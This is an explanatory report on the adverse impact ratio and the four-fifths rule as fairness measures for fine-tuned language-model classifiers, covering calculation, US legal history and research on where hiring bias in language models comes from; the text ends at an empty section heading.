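# The adverse impact ratio as a fairness measure for language-model classifiers, and why fine-tuned generative models can fail it

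## What the adverse impact ratio measures and how a language model classifies

The adverse impact ratio (AIR), also called the impact ratio or the disparate impact ratio, compares how often two groups of people receive a favourable decision, such as an interview, a loan or a place on a course. A value of 1 means that both groups receive the decision at the same rate. A value below 0.8 is the usual warning sign, a convention that US enforcement agencies adopted in the 1970s. The ratio was first used to oversee hiring in the United States, and auditors and researchers now apply it to software that makes or recommends such decisions, including systems built on large language models.

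A developer who wants a language model to sort applications will often fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples labelled with the right answer. The resulting classifier can be accurate and still have an AIR below 0.8. Researchers disagree about whether the shortfall comes from what the model learned before fine-tuning, from the fine-tuning examples, or from the rule that turns the model's output into a yes or a no. Few studies compute the ratio for fine-tuned generative models, so much of the evidence comes from research on language models without fine-tuning, older kinds of classifier, and other measures of fairness.

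### Computing the ratio

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who receive the favourable decision, divided by the number whom the procedure assessed. The AIR divides this rate by the selection rate of a reference group:

AIR = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the reference group

Suppose a classifier assesses 600 people in group A and selects 300, and assesses 400 people in group B and selects 140. The selection rates are 50% and 35%. Group A has the higher rate and is the reference, so the AIR for group B is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold. To reach 0.80, the classifier would have to select 40% of group B, or 160 people, 20 more than it did.

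The procedure is the same with several groups. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies describe it in *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). An evaluator computes every group's rate, divides each of the others by the highest, and checks for results under four-fifths. In the agencies' example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indian applicants is under four-fifths.

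The ratio depends on several choices, including which group is the reference. The EEOC uses the group with the highest selection rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. Much of the computer science literature instead fixes the reference group in advance. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) puts the majority or "default" group in the denominator and compares every other group with it. Under that convention the ratio can exceed 1, and a check for values below 0.8 will miss a disadvantage to the reference group.

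Recent results on language models show that the choice of reference group matters in practice. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by language-model agents, reports a hiring experiment in which Anthropic's Sonnet model selected 50.0% of candidates with names coded as white and male and 64.6% of those with names coded as Black and female. The published ratio uses the most-selected group as the reference and is 0.774, which fails the 0.8 threshold. Using white men as the reference instead gives 1.29, which passes. The experiment used only 24 synthetic profiles, and this was the only one of 34 comparisons to fall below 0.8. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) divides the protected group's rate by the unprotected group's and reports a baseline gender ratio of 2.44. Dividing the other way gives about 0.41.

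The lowest ratio also depends on how people are divided into groups. New York City's *Bias Audit* rule, which covers automated hiring tools, requires separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. In the rule's example, women have a ratio of 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84, so the tool passes for both sex and race or ethnicity. Among the combined categories, however, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, which fails. Dividing groups further can never raise the lowest ratio, because each group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so the highest and lowest subgroup rates are at least as far apart as those of the original groups. It also produces very small groups. The failing category in the example has 17 members, of whom the tool selected seven. The rule lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than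 2% of the data.

Finally, the ratio depends on which decisions the auditor pools. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied four million job applications scored by one vendor's models. The models were conventional classifiers, not language models, and scored applicants on their play in online games. Across all positions together, they recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 136 of the 772 positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin. Higher ratios in other positions had offset these in the pooled figure. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, and a ratio can cover only people whose group the auditor knows.

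### Ratio against difference

The same two selection rates also yield a difference, in percentage points, and the two summaries can point in opposite directions. The reason is visible if one rewrites the formula:

AIR = 1 − (gap between the rates ÷ reference group's rate)

A gap of a given size between two groups' rates lowers the ratio more when the reference group's rate is low. The ratio falls below 0.8 when the gap exceeds one fifth of the reference rate, which is 19.6 points when that rate is 98%, 10 points when it is 50%, and 0.4 points when it is 2%.

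| Reference group's rate | Other group's rate | AIR | Gap in points | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 0.92 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.005 |

In the first row, the ratio passes comfortably even though the classifier rejects 2% of one group and 10% of the other, a fivefold difference. In the last row, the classifier rejects nearly everyone in both groups, and the ratio fails although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. Selective procedures are therefore more likely to fail the threshold than lenient ones, and if the reference group's rate is zero, the ratio is undefined. The ratio is also less reliable when a group is small. In the legal-document study, where one gender group had only 69 documents, the gender ratio under the proposed method was 3.56 with a standard deviation of 0.73 across five training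 runs, and the paper drew no conclusions from it.

The asymmetry is also why the choice of favourable outcome matters. In hiring, the favourable outcome is usually obvious. For a model that flags fraud or sorts patients by urgency, an analyst could count either the flag or its absence, and the two counts give different ratios. In an early example from the EEOC's guidance, a rule disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the rule passes with a ratio of 0.94, although it screens out Hispanic applicants at two and a half times the rate of white applicants. The agencies would still have treated this as adverse impact because the figures came from a large national sample.

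*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026), a benchmark of models that answer questions about images, measured how often each model gave an unfavourable answer about the person in a photograph. On hiring questions, Qwen3-VL did so for 0.3% of women and 1.4% of men, a gap of 1.1 points but a ratio of nearly five to one. On healthcare questions, Llama 3.2 Vision did so for 46.2% of women and 58.0% of men, a gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3. An AIR instead compares the shares of each group that avoided an unfavourable answer. Computed from the published rates, Qwen3-VL passes at 0.99 and Llama 3.2 Vision fails at 0.78, even though Qwen3-VL has the larger relative disparity in unfavourable answers. *FairLens* reports gaps and ratios together for this reason, and doing the same seems safer for text classifiers too.

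### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity means that selection rates are equal across groups, which is the same as an AIR of 1. Researchers usually report departures from it as a difference in rates, so a "demographic parity gap" measures the same disparity as the AIR on another scale. Converting one to the other requires at least one of the underlying rates. A gap of 0.15 could come from rates of 50% and 35%, which give an AIR of 0.70, or from 95% and 80%, which give an AIR of 0.84. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for language-model applications that computes either differences or ratios of predicted rates.

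Neither version uses the true labels. Both are therefore easy to compute from a list of decisions and group memberships, but they don't measure whether the decisions were right. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made two objections to demographic parity on this ground in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A classifier can satisfy parity by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor when the true outcome is more common in one group.

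Their alternative, equalised odds, compares people who have the same true label. It requires every group to have the same true positive rate, which is the share of people with a favourable label whom the classifier selects, and the same false positive rate, which is the share of people with an unfavourable label whom it selects. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

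The two ideas meet in a single identity. If a group's base rate is the share of its members whose true or recorded label is favourable, then

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If the base rates in groups A and B are 50% and 35%, a perfect classifier selects 300 people from group A and 140 from group B, which gives an AIR of 0.70. It satisfies equalised odds because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups. A worse classifier that selects 80% of the people with favourable labels and 20% of the others in each group also satisfies equalised odds, but its selection rates are 50% and 41%, which gives an AIR of 0.82. Only the less accurate classifier clears the threshold, because making errors at the same rates in both groups brings their selection rates closer together.

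The right measure depends on how reliable the labels are and what the decision is for. *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness* (Bouchard, 2024) recommends parity measures only where predicted rates ought to be roughly equal. Screening job applicants may be such a case, while equal rates may be undesirable when predicting certain diseases. For other tasks, the paper recommends measures of error. Equalised odds, an error measure, assumes that the labels are correct. If past recruiters undervalued group B, a classifier can match their decisions equally well in both groups and carry the undervaluation forward.

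### How a language model becomes a classifier

A large language model is trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. A classifier has to return one of a few fixed classes, and there are three common ways to make a language model do this.

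The simplest way to classify with a language model is to prompt it for an answer. The developer puts the application into a prompt with an instruction such as "Answer Yes or No: should this candidate go to interview?", and a short program maps the generated answer to a decision. The prompt can also include a few solved cases. The developer needs a rule for output that does not fit the classes, such as a hedge, a refusal or a full paragraph. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same application may get different answers on different runs. Always taking the most probable token largely removes that variation.

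A second method uses the model's token probabilities directly instead of generating an answer. The developer takes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the point where the answer would begin and rescales them to sum to one. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score for "Yes" is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. A decision threshold, often 0.5, then separates the selected from the rejected. This method requires access to these probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

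Third, the developer can add an output layer. The model represents each passage as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The output layer multiplies these numbers by weights, sums them and converts the total into a probability for each class. This is the standard design for encoder classifiers such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. An encoder processes the whole text at once, so its representation of each word draws on the words before and after it. A generative model processes text from left to right, so developers usually apply the output layer to the vector at the last token, the only position that draws on the entire text. Like an encoder classifier, the model then produces no answer in words. In this report, "generative classifier" refers only to the first two methods, in which a word or its probability determines the class.

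The added layer of an encoder classifier starts with random weights, so its decisions are meaningless before fine-tuning. A generative model can classify without being trained for the task, so it already has selection rates and an AIR, and fine-tuning starts from any disparities they show. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports AIRs for general-purpose models that scored job candidates. The lowest ratios by race were about 0.77 for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.81 for DeepSeek R1.

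Whatever the method, calculating the AIR requires a yes or a no for each person. If a model returns a score or a rating, the analyst must choose a cutoff. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) had a model rate candidates from 1 to 5 and computed the ratio three times, using minimum ratings of 3, 4 and 5 for selection. New York City's rule for tools that score candidates sets the cutoff at the median and compares the share of each group that scores above it. Each text must also belong to a person whose group is known. The ratio can therefore be used for a model that sorts customers' complaints by sentiment if each complaint has an identifiable author, but not for one that sorts product manuals by topic, because there are no selection rates to compare.

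### What fine-tuning changes, and what it leaves out

Fine-tuning uses labelled examples to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the correct labels become more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This is 0.11 when the probability was 0.9, 0.69 when it was 0.5, and 2.30 when it was 0.1, so the error is largest for confident mistakes. Training lowers the average error over all examples. The label is a word such as "Yes" for a generative classifier and a class in the added layer for an encoder classifier, but both are trained this way.

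Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory when there are billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less memory. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, and only these thin matrices change during training. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA correction of rank 8 uses a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. LoRA limits how the model can change, but it doesn't alter the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

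That measure has no term for group membership or selection rates. It adds up errors over individuals, so a developer who wants equal selection rates has to specify that goal separately. Matching the labels can also conflict with equalising selection rates. With base rates of 50% and 35%, a classifier that matched every label would have to change some correct decisions to raise its AIR to 0.80, and ordinary fine-tuning would treat each change as an error. The classifier could select 20 more people from group B whose labels are unfavourable, or reject 38 people from group A whose labels are favourable.

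Real training labels can already show adverse impact. In *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues trained conventional classifiers on one organisation's screening decisions for 2,501 job applicants. The organisation had passed 60% of white applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants. Relative to white applicants, the ratios were 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants, so a model that learned those decisions perfectly would fail for both groups.

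A classifier can fail even when its labels pass. Suppose 50% of group A and 42.5% of group B have favourable labels, so the labels pass with an AIR of 0.85. In group A, the classifier selects 90% of the people with favourable labels and 10% of the others. In group B, it selects 80% and 5%. Its accuracy is 90% in group A and 89% in group B, a gap few developers would notice. But it selects 50% of group A and 37% of group B, so it fails with an AIR of 0.74.

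## Where the four-fifths threshold comes from and its legal standing

The four-fifths threshold began as a way for government investigators to choose which employers to examine. It is not the legal test for discrimination in the United States, although fairness software often presents it as one. A ratio below 0.8 can help start a case against an employer, but a court has to settle several other questions before finding a violation.

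### From *Griggs* to the Uniform Guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court decided in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) that the ban covers more than deliberate discrimination. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had restricted Black employees to its lowest-paid department. It required a high-school diploma for jobs in the other departments, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had a diploma, compared with 18% of Black men. In another case involving the same tests, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 6% of Black candidates. The ratios of the Black rate to the white rate are 0.53 for diplomas and 0.10 for the tests, although the Court did not apply a four-fifths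 rule.

The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that either requirement was related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII also covers "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Lawyers call this disparate impact, and they call intentional discrimination disparate treatment.

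*Griggs* did not settle how large a gap had to be to count as disparate impact. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the 80% figure to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official justification for it, only an account from a meeting of its drafters. By that account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff could not carry one out. Some favoured a threshold of 70% and others 90%, and they settled on 80% as a first check. An employer who passed it would not face statistical testing. By 1974 a federal office that oversaw government contractors was using the same figure to trigger closer scrutiny.

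Four federal agencies, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, adopted the threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact". A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants unusual.

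Under the Guidelines, investigators also begin with the whole selection process, which matters for a classifier that handles only one stage. Suppose a language model sends 50% of group A and 35% of group B to interview, an AIR of 0.70. Interviewers then hire 20% of the interviewees from group A and 24% of those from group B. Overall, the employer hires 10% of group A and 8.4% of group B, an AIR of 0.84. Because this is above the four-fifths threshold, the agencies would not usually examine the classifier separately, though they reserved the right to do so in some circumstances, such as when a procedure perpetuates earlier discrimination. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), however, the Supreme Court held that a satisfactory overall result does not protect an employer from a claim about a single stage.

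### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Congress wrote the disparate impact framework into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sets out its three steps in a memorandum that otherwise argues for narrowing it, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

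1. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

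The AIR bears only on the first step, where it is only part of the evidence. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the better jobs. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance was not enough, because the workers had to identify the specific practice that produced it. An AIR computed on a classifier's own decisions isolates one practice, but it doesn't settle whom to compare. Watkins and Chen give the example of a fire department that hires from all of New York City to serve Brooklyn. An analyst could compare its firefighters with the population of the city or of the borough, and some cases have failed because the comparison population was too broad. Courts also give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule.

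At the second step, the employer has to justify what the classifier measures, a process called validation in the Guidelines. The employer can do this in one of three ways, by showing that scores correlate with job performance, that the test's content resembles the work, or that the test measures characteristics that matter for the job. Accuracy on held-out labels would not by itself meet any of these standards if the labels are recruiters' past decisions. It shows that the model agrees with the recruiters, but the employer still has to show that the recruiters picked people who did the job well.

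The third step depends on what else the employer could have used. Under the EEOC's text, employers should look for alternatives as part of any validation study, including other ways of using the same procedure, and should prefer the one with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid". For a fine-tuned model, the alternatives could include another training run or a different decision threshold. These usually cost much less to try than a new written exam, so an employer may find it harder to argue that it had no other option.

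A classifier with an AIR of 0.70 could therefore be lawful if it predicts job performance well and no equally good alternative has less adverse impact. Even with an AIR of 0.85, a classifier could be unlawful if the gap is statistically significant and the model measures nothing relevant to the job.

### How a screening rule became a fairness metric

In computer science, "disparate impact" often means the ratio itself. Feldman and colleagues, whose fixed reference group came up earlier, defined a dataset as having disparate impact if its ratio was 0.8 or lower. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in the first version of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that this definition confuses one piece of evidence with a legal conclusion. They go through the changes needed to get from the Guidelines to the formula:

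- The Guidelines describe what agencies will generally regard as evidence, while the formula defines disparate impact.
- The Guidelines cover employment decisions, while the formula covers any decision with a favourable outcome.
- The Guidelines compare several racial or ethnic groups, while the formula divides people into two.
- The Guidelines use the group with the highest rate as the reference, while the formula uses the majority group.

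A programmer can undo the last two changes by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate. Restoring the legal context is harder, because the programmer can't tell from a table of decisions whether a requirement is related to the job or whether the employer turned down a better alternative.

The confusion spread through software. Six of the seven fairness tools that Watkins and Chen examined in 2022 suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation for one of them, Audit-AI, called 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates, for which the Guidelines set no such range. Microsoft's Fairlearn, the seventh, suggested no threshold, but one data scientist who found none there took 80% from IBM's toolkit instead. The problem remains when a tool avoids the legal term and calls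 the measure an "adverse impact ratio". Fairplay AI's mortgage tool uses that name with an 80% cutoff, although the main federal fair-lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule.

The rule can still work as a screen. The EEOC was facing up to 80,000 investigations a year in 1978 and needed some way to decide which to pursue. Its 1979 guidance calls the threshold a "rule of thumb" that is "not intended as a legal definition". The calculation needs only four counts for any pair of groups, and a developer can easily repeat it for each new version of a model. Because the rule tolerates modest gaps, it also directs attention to the larger ones. Watkins and colleagues object to treating the result as a verdict, and that objection seems right. In a later paper, they add the practical risk that developers will optimise a model to clear 0.8 and stop there.

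### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results that includes the impact ratio for each group.

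For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the overall median. The auditor then doesn't need to know the employer's cutoff, but the result can differ from the AIR of the actual decisions. Suppose a model scores 100 people from each of two groups, and 54 from group A and 46 from group B are above the median. The published ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 12 are from group A and 8 from group B, the AIR is 0.67. The two measures can also differ when scores are coarse. If a language model rates applicants from 1 to 5 and the median rating is 4, the scoring rate counts only those with a 5, even if the employer also interviews everyone with a 4.

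Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. In the city's own example, the employer would have to include the ratio of 0.789 for Native American women in the summary, but would not have to change or withdraw the tool. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although the figure might help someone bring a discrimination claim under another law.

### The federal retreat and the state rules

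On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to move away from enforcing disparate impact liability. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement.

The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Its central argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results have a reason to adjust their decisions by race, which is itself discrimination. The office cited *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The office accepted that Title VII includes disparate impact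 but read all three steps in the employer's favour. At the first step, the person suing would need strong proof that the practice itself caused the gap. At the second, the employer would need only a rational business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests would be presumed to be job-related. At the third, any alternative would have to work just as well at no greater cost. On this reading, a language model that screens applications for relevant experience would probably pass the second step without a validation study. The office still allowed statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

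Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, disputes that the law forces employers to favour anyone. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that it forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects workers of every race and sex. She also thinks the requirement to justify a screening tool is especially useful for AI, because it gives employers a reason to check that the tool predicts job performance. The Guidelines let an employer defend a disparity through validation, so the office's description of them as imposing liability for "disparate effects alone" is hard to accept. The office's better argument is that validation is too burdensome to be a real defence. It counted between 19 and 34 items of "essential" documentation, depending on the kind of study. So the two sides disagree mostly about how much an employer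 should have to prove, and much less about whether a low ratio is enough to establish a violation.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines in two parts. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency scheduled the withdrawal of the interpretive part, which covers validation, for November 2026, effective January 2027. Withdrawing the record-keeping requirements was only a proposal and still needed public comment. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed withdrawal had gone to the White House for review. No final withdrawal had been reported by early December, so the Guidelines appeared to be still in force.

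Withdrawal would remove the main federal statement of the four-fifths rule, but it would not repeal disparate impact law. The three steps are in Title VII, which contains no numerical threshold and which only Congress can amend. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the June opinion did not change the statute or end private and state-law claims. Courts could still adopt the Justice Department's narrower reading. They could also continue to treat the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive after the EEOC withdraws them, though National Law Review regards that question as open. The EEOC's plan does not cover the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines, but one of them, the Justice Department, is unlikely to enforce rules it considers unconstitutional. Employers would lose an accepted method of defending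 a selection tool and would still be open to private lawsuits.

California has moved in the opposite direction. Since October 1, 2025, its civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years. In a discrimination case, either side can point to the employer's testing for bias, including how recent and thorough it was, what it found and what the employer did about the results. A lack of testing can also count as evidence, so an employer that never calculates the ratio takes a risk.

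## The view that the disparity is inherited from pre-training and alignment

An employer who fine-tunes a language model starts with one that its developer has already trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, mostly web pages and books. In alignment training, which includes instruction tuning, the developer uses curated examples and human preferences to train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The inheritance view holds that the model learns during these stages to associate signs of group membership with outcomes such as getting hired, and that fine-tuning on a few thousand applications changes it too little to remove those associations. The classifier's AIR could then fall below 0.8 even if the AIR of its training labels is well above 0.8.

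### How a cue reaches the decision

A link can matter only if the application contains a cue to the person's group. Names are the obvious cue, but removing them isn't enough. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés, using either historically Black colleges (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White ones (Georgetown or Emory). This line alone shifted models' interview decisions. Dialect can have a similar effect. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which African American English led language models to suggest less prestigious jobs.

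Keita and colleagues also tested whether models recognise such cues by asking four models which group a résumé suggested. Each version of the résumé combined a name with other signs, such as affiliations. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for White versions, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear.

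Each layer of a language model represents text as vectors, and a difference between groups can correspond to a direction in that vector space. Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race by taking the difference between the average vectors for texts about Black people and texts about White people, and they found one for gender the same way. While a model screened résumés, they moved its vectors to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. Gaps in interview rates had reached 12 percentage points across the models they tested. In the models they edited, the gaps were usually under 1 point afterward and always under 2.5, which indicates that the decisions had depended on these directions. The directions came from a separate set of synthetic texts, so they were not specific to the résumés. Editing the race direction also shrank the gap between résumés listing different colleges.

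Language models seem to learn links between groups and stereotypes early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. They measured how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence (such as one calling Italians lazy) a higher probability than its opposite (the same sentence calling them diligent). In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, this preference rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. The preference tended to be stronger when the training text paired the group with the stereotyped word more often.

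The final step in the argument concerns fine-tuning itself. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, set it out for a simple classifier that gives each feature of an input a weight. For each fine-tuning example, the training algorithm lowers each weight in proportion to

(predicted probability − label) × value of the feature

where the label is 1 or 0. A feature that is zero in every fine-tuning example therefore keeps its old weight. Suppose a pre-trained classifier subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds of anyone who attended a certain college, and none of the fine-tuning résumés mentions that college. An applicant from there whose chance of selection would otherwise be 50% has a chance of 38%, a ratio of 0.76.

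If the college does appear in the fine-tuning data, the result depends on the labels. When its applicants succeed as often as others with the same record, the classifier underestimates them, and training on these errors moves the inherited negative weight towards zero. If only a few résumés mention the college, this correction is weak, and training may stop before it is complete. When past recruiters also marked these applicants down, the weight helps the classifier predict the labels, so training keeps it.

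This reasoning is exact only for a simple classifier, such as a new output layer on top of a frozen model. Full fine-tuning and LoRA change weights inside the network that affect many features at once, so a correction for one feature can change how the model responds to another, including a cue that never appears in the fine-tuning data.

### Image models that kept their biases

Salman and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. In one experiment they pre-trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using photographs in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. The model learned to treat gender as a sign of age. They then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old men, young men, old women and young women, so gender no longer helped predict age. The classifier was still more likely to label men old and women young, whether they fine-tuned only the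 last layer or the whole network.

A second experiment shows when fine-tuning can remove a bias learned in pre-training. The researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in the pre-training data, then fine-tuned the model on other image tasks without squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused errors, though fewer when they had retrained the whole network. Spreading squares evenly across all classes in the fine-tuning data removed the bias when they retrained the whole network, but not when they retrained only the last layer.

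Balanced data therefore removed the networks' reliance on an artificial cue, a yellow square, but not the link between gender and age, even when every weight could change. This may be because the square is easy to isolate, while gender affects much of a face. Names and dialect in a résumé are probably harder to isolate than the square but easier than gender in a face. The comparison is loose because these were small image networks and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the gender bias.

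### What alignment changes

The largest comparison of hiring decisions finds that most of the effect appears after alignment, which is evidence against pre-training as the only source of disparities. That comparison, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), tested 20 instruction-tuned and 9 pre-trained models on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two résumés that differed in qualifications and stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. The researchers estimated how much each characteristic affected the choice with everything else equal.

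They report the result as a log discrimination ratio, the natural logarithm of one group's selection rate divided by the other's for otherwise identical candidates. Zero means equal treatment, and a value above 0.223 or below -0.223 means the lower rate is less than 0.8 times the higher. The last two columns below show the published figures converted to the lower rate divided by the higher. The figures for human employers come from a review of 169 correspondence experiments that Wang and colleagues used as a benchmark.

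| Comparison | Pre-trained models (log ratio) | Instruction-tuned models (log ratio) | Instruction-tuned models (lower ÷ higher) | Human employers (lower ÷ higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female and male | +0.026 | +0.119 | 0.89, men lower | 0.96, men lower |
| Black and White | +0.019 | +0.079 | 0.92, White lower | 0.68, Black lower |
| Disabled and non-disabled | −0.035 | −0.066 | 0.94, disabled lower | 0.59, disabled lower |

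On average, instruction-tuned models would meet the four-fifths threshold on all three comparisons, and human employers would fail it on race and disability. These ratios are not AIRs for a real applicant pool, where qualifications may also differ between groups.

To isolate the effect of alignment, Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of pre-trained and aligned models. After alignment, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates was two and a half times as large. But the pre-trained models had barely responded to anything in the résumés, including experience and grades, and alignment also made the weights on qualifications three to five times as large. Converted to years of education using the published coefficients, the advantage for women rose from 1.2 years to 1.3, the advantage for Black candidates rose from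 0.9 to 1.0, and the disability penalty fell from 1.6 to 0.9.

Alignment therefore increased the models' responsiveness to the whole résumé much more than it increased the weight of group membership relative to merit. The AIR still gets worse because it depends on the absolute size of the group effect. A model that picks almost at random has an AIR near 1 whatever associations it has learned, and the disparity appears once the model starts to distinguish between candidates. Task fine-tuning also makes a model more responsive to résumés, so it could reveal a disparity in the same way, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

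The search for the source of the disability penalty used the alignment data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data. Of 110,295 safety examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.8% gender and 5.1% race. Examples containing arguments for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. In the largest Olmo model, alignment had shifted the effect of being female or Black towards hiring by the final layer, and the effect of being disabled slightly against it. These findings are consistent with the penalty coming from the alignment data but do not establish it, since nobody retrained the model with more examples about disability.

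Yahia and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that post-training largely preserves the biases of pre-training. In three model families, the layers that contributed to stereotyped preferences were almost the same before and after alignment. Copying internal activity between the two versions of a model, in either direction, restored the preference about as well as using the model's own activity. The strength of the preferences changed only modestly. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

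The two studies measure different behaviour, so both could be right. Alignment may leave a model's association between a group and a trait intact but change how the model uses it when asked to choose an employee. Smaller findings support both explanations. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised expertise scores but mostly kept demographic groups in the same order. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave models a demographic profile and asked them to judge texts as a member of that group would. Before instruction tuning, each group's profile moved the model's judgements closer to that group's. Afterwards, the profiles still did so for White people and men, but moved the model's judgements further away for Black people, Asian people and women.

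### When the favoured group reverses

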